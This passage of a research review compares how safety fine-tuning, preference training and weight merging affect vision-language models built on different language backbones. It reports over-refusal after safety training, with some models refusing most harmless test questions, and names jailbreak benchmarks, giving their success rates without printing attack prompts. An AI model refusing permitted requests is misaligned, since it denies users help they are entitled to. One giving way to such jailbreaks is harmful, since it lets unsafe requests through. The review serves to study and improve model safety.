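| | Vicuna v1.5 | 47.7% | 89.9% | 29.5% | 59.2% |
| Image-text preference pairs | Tulu 2 | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 61.3% |
| | Vicuna v1.5 | 33.9% | 21.3% | 57.0% | 57.2% |
| Merged weights | Llama-2-chat | 0.3% | 0.7% | – | 61.6% |
| | Vicuna v1.5 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

### Safety examples during or after the conversion

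Mixing VLGuard into the training removed most unsafe answers to requests with images, whichever backbone the model used. Unsafe answers to written requests fell by only 10 points for Llama-2-chat and 8 for Vicuna.

Lee and colleagues blame a conflict between learning to use images and learning to refuse. To test this, they trained one copy of the converted Llama-2-chat on more image conversations and another on VLGuard, then compared hidden states on harmful requests. The conversations changed the states little, while VLGuard lowered the similarity to about 0.7 in the upper layers. This is weak evidence of a conflict, because the change in answers would alter those states even without one. A simpler explanation is that VLGuard makes up less than 1% of the training data and contains no refusals of text-only requests.

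Fine-tuning on VLGuard after the conversion cut unsafe answers to about 1% for both backbones, but the models then refused most harmless XSTest questions. Llama-2-chat refused 73.2% of them, close to its 68.0% before conversion. Vicuna refused 92.8%, more than three times its original rate. Safety training may therefore increase over-refusal less when the backbone is already strict.

Most of the over-refusal probably comes from the fine-tuning data, though. When Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B, which is built on Vicuna, on VLGuard alone, it refused 58.4% of XSTest's harmless questions. Adding 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples lowered that to 19.2%, while refusals of XSTest's harmful questions fell only from 100% to 94.0%. Adding 5,000 text-only Alpaca examples instead worked almost as well. Lee and colleagues describe fine-tuning on VLGuard without any such examples.

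Their fine-tuned models also scored about a third lower on three tests of image understanding. For Llama-2-chat, most of this drop comes from one test, MME, where accuracy fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. Guessing would score about 50% on MME, because each question has two possible answers, so the model most likely refused to answer or replied in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise. Its average on the other two tests fell only from 66.2% to 62.2%.

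### Preference pairs

For preference training, Lee and colleagues used Tulu 2 in place of Llama-2-chat, which had already been through RLHF. Training on text-only pairs reduced unsafe answers to written requests but barely helped with images. Training on image-text pairs reduced unsafe answers in both cases but increased over-refusal.

After conversion, Tulu 2 gave more unsafe answers than Vicuna to written requests, but it gave fewer after safety training on either set of pairs. Training on the text-only pairs lowered Tulu 2's rate of unsafe answers by 24 points and Vicuna's by 11.

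This may have little to do with the backbones themselves, because Lee and colleagues largely took their DPO settings from Tulu 2's developers, and those may suit Tulu 2 better. Tulu 2's combined figure of 19.5% also looks too low. Its separate results, 4.6% on SORRY-Bench and 25.4% on WildJailbreak, would average about 23% if weighted as the other rows appear to be. That is still well below Vicuna's 33.9%.

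### Merging two models

Merging combines two finished models without further training. The formula that Lee and colleagues used is:

θ_merged = α × θ_safe + (1 − α) × θ_chat

Here θ_safe is the set of weights of the model fine-tuned on VLGuard, and θ_chat is the set of weights of a copy trained on about 46,000 further image conversations. Lee and colleagues set α to 0.4, so each weight in the merged model is 40% of the safe model's value plus 60% of the chat model's.

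The merged models stayed as safe as the VLGuard models, and Vicuna's refusals of harmless questions fell from 92.8% to 31.1%. Image understanding recovered to 61.6% for Llama-2-chat but only to 49.4% for Vicuna.

That 12-point gap could have causes other than the backbone's alignment. Lee and colleagues report only an average for Vicuna, and a further 37-point loss on MME alone would explain the whole gap. The VLGuard version of the Llama-2-chat model lost 59 points on that test. They also chose the ratio by comparing several values for the Llama-2-chat model on the same tests, so another ratio might suit Vicuna better.

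Merging can even combine different backbones. Lee and colleagues merged the safety-tuned Llama-2-chat model with the converted Tulu 2, which had no safety training. The merged model gave unsafe answers to 1.2% of written requests and 1.8% of those with images, and scored 61.6% on image understanding. Both backbones descend from Llama 2, which probably keeps their weights similar enough to average. For a builder who plans to merge, a shared ancestor may matter more than how strict each backbone was.

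### Backbone or noise

Llama-2-chat did better than Vicuna in all 11 comparisons that the table allows, but the comparisons are not independent. The merged models contain the VLGuard models, and Llama-2-chat already scored higher on image understanding before any safety training. Lee and colleagues also report only one result for each version.

The six-point gap in unsafe text answers after mixed training is small enough to doubt, given that the two results for the untuned Llama-2-chat model differ by four points. The 20-point gap in over-refusal is too large to come from the choice of questions, but it is smaller than the 34-point gap between Lee and colleagues' Vicuna model and the one Zong and colleagues trained on VLGuard alone. Those two models share a backbone and safety data, so training settings or scoring can shift the rate by that much. The 20-point gap is therefore poor evidence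 for an effect of the backbone.

Zong and colleagues' comparison suggests that safety training can erase most of the difference between backbones. They trained LLaVA-1.5 7B and MiniGPT-v2, which is built on Llama-2-chat, on VLGuard. When this training followed the model's original training, they also included 5,000 ordinary examples from that model's original data.

| Model and safety training | XSTest harmful questions refused | XSTest harmless questions refused | Failures on AdvBench with push to agree | Failures on harmful images |
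|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, mixed in | 96.0% | 17.6% | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| MiniGPT-v2, mixed in | 96.0% | 16.0% | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, afterwards | 94.0% | 19.2% | 13.1% | 0.2% |
| MiniGPT-v2, afterwards | 94.0% | 18.8% | 4.8% | 12.4% |

Before this training, MiniGPT-v2's refusal rate on the harmful XSTest questions was 10 percentage points higher than LLaVA-1.5's. Afterwards, the two models had the same refusal rate on the harmful questions and nearly the same rate on the harmless ones. MiniGPT-v2's lead under the instruction to agree shrank from 56 points to between 5 and 8, partly because both models' failure rates were now low.

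MiniGPT-v2 was still worse than LLaVA-1.5 at refusing harmful images. The stricter backbone is unlikely to be the cause, because the two models also process images differently, and in the later runs MiniGPT-v2 was trained for one pass over the safety data while LLaVA-1.5 was trained for three.

### Why mixed training looks better in one study

Zong and colleagues found that mixing in VLGuard cut LLaVA-1.5 7B's failure rate on AdvBench from 6.5% to 0.2%. Lee and colleagues found that it still left about half of the answers to written requests unsafe. Much of the difference comes from the requests, since AdvBench's are blatant and WildJailbreak's disguised ones dominate Lee and colleagues' text average. With VLGuard mixed in, their Llama-2-chat model gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of the WildJailbreak requests but only 15.8% of SORRY-Bench's more direct ones.

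The measured benefit of safety training also depends on how failures are judged. Phrase matching counts an answer as a failure if it contains no refusal phrase. By that measure, mixed training cut LLaVA-1.5 7B's failure rate on XSTest's harmful questions from 26.5% to 4.0%. With Llama Guard as the judge, the rate on the same tests fell only from 11.0% to 8.0%. At least half of the answers Llama Guard flagged after training must therefore contain a refusal phrase. Lee and colleagues used a later version of Llama Guard, so their method would tend to show a smaller benefit than phrase matching.

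A third group's results fit this account. *PRISM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested VLGuard-trained LLaVA-1.5 on two kinds of jailbreak. The training reduced the model's failure rate from 65.6% to 48.8% on jailbreaks adapted from attacks on text-only models, and to almost zero on those designed for vision-language models. VLGuard training seems to make LLaVA-1.5 refuse plain requests and harmful images, but to protect it much less against disguised text unless VLGuard is the only training data.

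### Whether text-only safety data is enough

Text-only safety examples are cheaper to collect, and many already exist for language models. If they also protected against harmful images, a builder could reuse the data that made the backbone strict.

Zong and colleagues found that text-only safety training did little to stop LLaVA-1.5 7B from following harmful instructions in images. They fine-tuned the model on a text-only safety set and 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples. The failure rate on AdvBench fell to zero, and the failure rate under the instruction to agree fell to 8.9%, slightly lower than with VLGuard. On FigStep, where the image carries the harmful instruction, the failure rate fell only from 90.4% to 87.0%, whereas training with VLGuard brought it to zero.

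Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *VLSBench* on several common image benchmarks. Their text-only training set had 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers and 1,000 ordinary requests, to match VLGuard's size. On SafeBench, a test from FigStep's developers, training on this set raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's share of safe answers from 50.6% to 96.4%, while training on VLGuard raised it to 99.2%.

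They argue that such benchmarks reveal the harm in the text. In the SafeBench items they used, the written question repeats what the image shows, so a model can refuse without using the image. To check this, they had a safety classifier judge each request with and without its image. On four benchmarks, fewer than 1% of the requests were harmful only when the image was included. With GPT-4o as the judge, the share was at most 5%. This largely resolves the dispute, because FigStep in its original form keeps the harmful words out of the text.

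Hu and colleagues then built a test of 2,241 image-text pairs whose written questions look harmless on their own. One question is how a child in the picture might accidentally drop a mixer. They used GPT-4o to grade the answers, counting a refusal or an appropriate warning as safe.

| Model | Safe answers, no added training | After text-only training | After VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 6.6% | 14.0% | 21.3% |
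| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 8.7% | 14.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 13.8% | 67.4% | 78.4% |

VLGuard did better than text-only training on every model, but the difference between models was much larger than the difference between the two kinds of data. Qwen2-VL with text-only training was far safer than either LLaVA-1.5 model with VLGuard. Qwen2-VL has a newer language backbone, a different image encoder and much more image-text training, so we can't tell from the table which of these helped. A model has to understand what a picture implies before it can refuse because of it, and LLaVA-1.5 may not understand pictures well enough to do that.

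Text-only data can help even when the harm is in the image. On the part of *MM-SafetyBench* where harmful words appear in the picture, Hu and colleagues' text-only training raised safe answers from 19.7% to 62.4% for LLaVA-1.5 7B and from 27.8% to 74.4% for Qwen2-VL. Training on VLGuard brought both models to about 95%. Text-only training helped less in Zong and colleagues' FigStep test, perhaps because their training mix included 5,000 ordinary examples, many of them questions about pictures. These could have taught the model to keep answering whenever it saw a picture.

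Studies of models' internal states suggest why safety training on text transfers only partly to inputs with images. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that, in several models, refusal directions computed from text alone also apply to inputs with images. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL 8B and Gemma 3 12B on risky combinations of image and text that they had failed to refuse. Adding a direction computed from harmful text made both models more likely to refuse. Both models, which come from different developers, could apparently use what they had learned from text, but the images often didn't trigger it.

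### Newer models given the same safety data

Several recent studies apply one safety method to several finished models, which differ in more than their language backbones.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, fine-tuned four models on VLGuard and averaged attack success over three sets of image-based attacks.

| Model | Attack success before | After VLGuard | Share of attacks still working |
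|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 38.8% | 14.4% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 42.1% | 16.0% | 38% |
| LLaVA-1.6 on Mistral 7B | 48.5% | 19.3% | 40% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 68.7% | 24.0% | 35% |

The training removed a similar share of successful attacks from every model, so their order did not change. The gap between the safest and the least safe shrank from 30 points to 10. Models that started safer kept some of their lead, unlike on Zong and colleagues' plain text questions. Yang and colleagues' own method, which trains on neutral questions about threatening images, left the models in the same order and worked better than text-only safety data on all four models.

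A model's safety before training doesn't always predict its safety afterward. In Li and colleagues' tests on harmful requests that each involve several images, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL started almost level, at 78.8% and 78.0% attack success. Training on VLGuard lowered these rates to 28.1% and 7.3%, while training on image-text preference pairs lowered them to 23.6% and 30.1%, reversing the order. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), which introduces another preference dataset, reports similarly uneven results across Qwen2-VL, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. The new dataset had its largest lead over one older dataset and its smallest lead over another on the same model. How well a model responds seems to depend on how well the data suits it, which a builder can learn only by testing.

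More capable models can also lose more usefulness. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training on VLGuard lowered Qwen2-VL's score on a test of general image skills from 54.4 to 17.7, but LLaVA-1.5's only from 13.1 to 12.3. After training on preference pairs, Qwen2-VL scored 46.8. Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern with VLGuard on an earlier version of the test, where Qwen2-VL lost 23 points and LLaVA-1.5 7B lost only 4.

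Recent models can also over-refuse after safety training. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* cites an experiment by Rong and colleagues (2026) in which the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL 8B refused 21.0% of harmless but risky-looking requests before VLGuard training and 95.0% after. In Yang and colleagues' test, the VLGuard version of Qwen3-VL 8B refused only 9.0% of harmless requests, but those were ordinary questions about pictures that gave it little reason to refuse.
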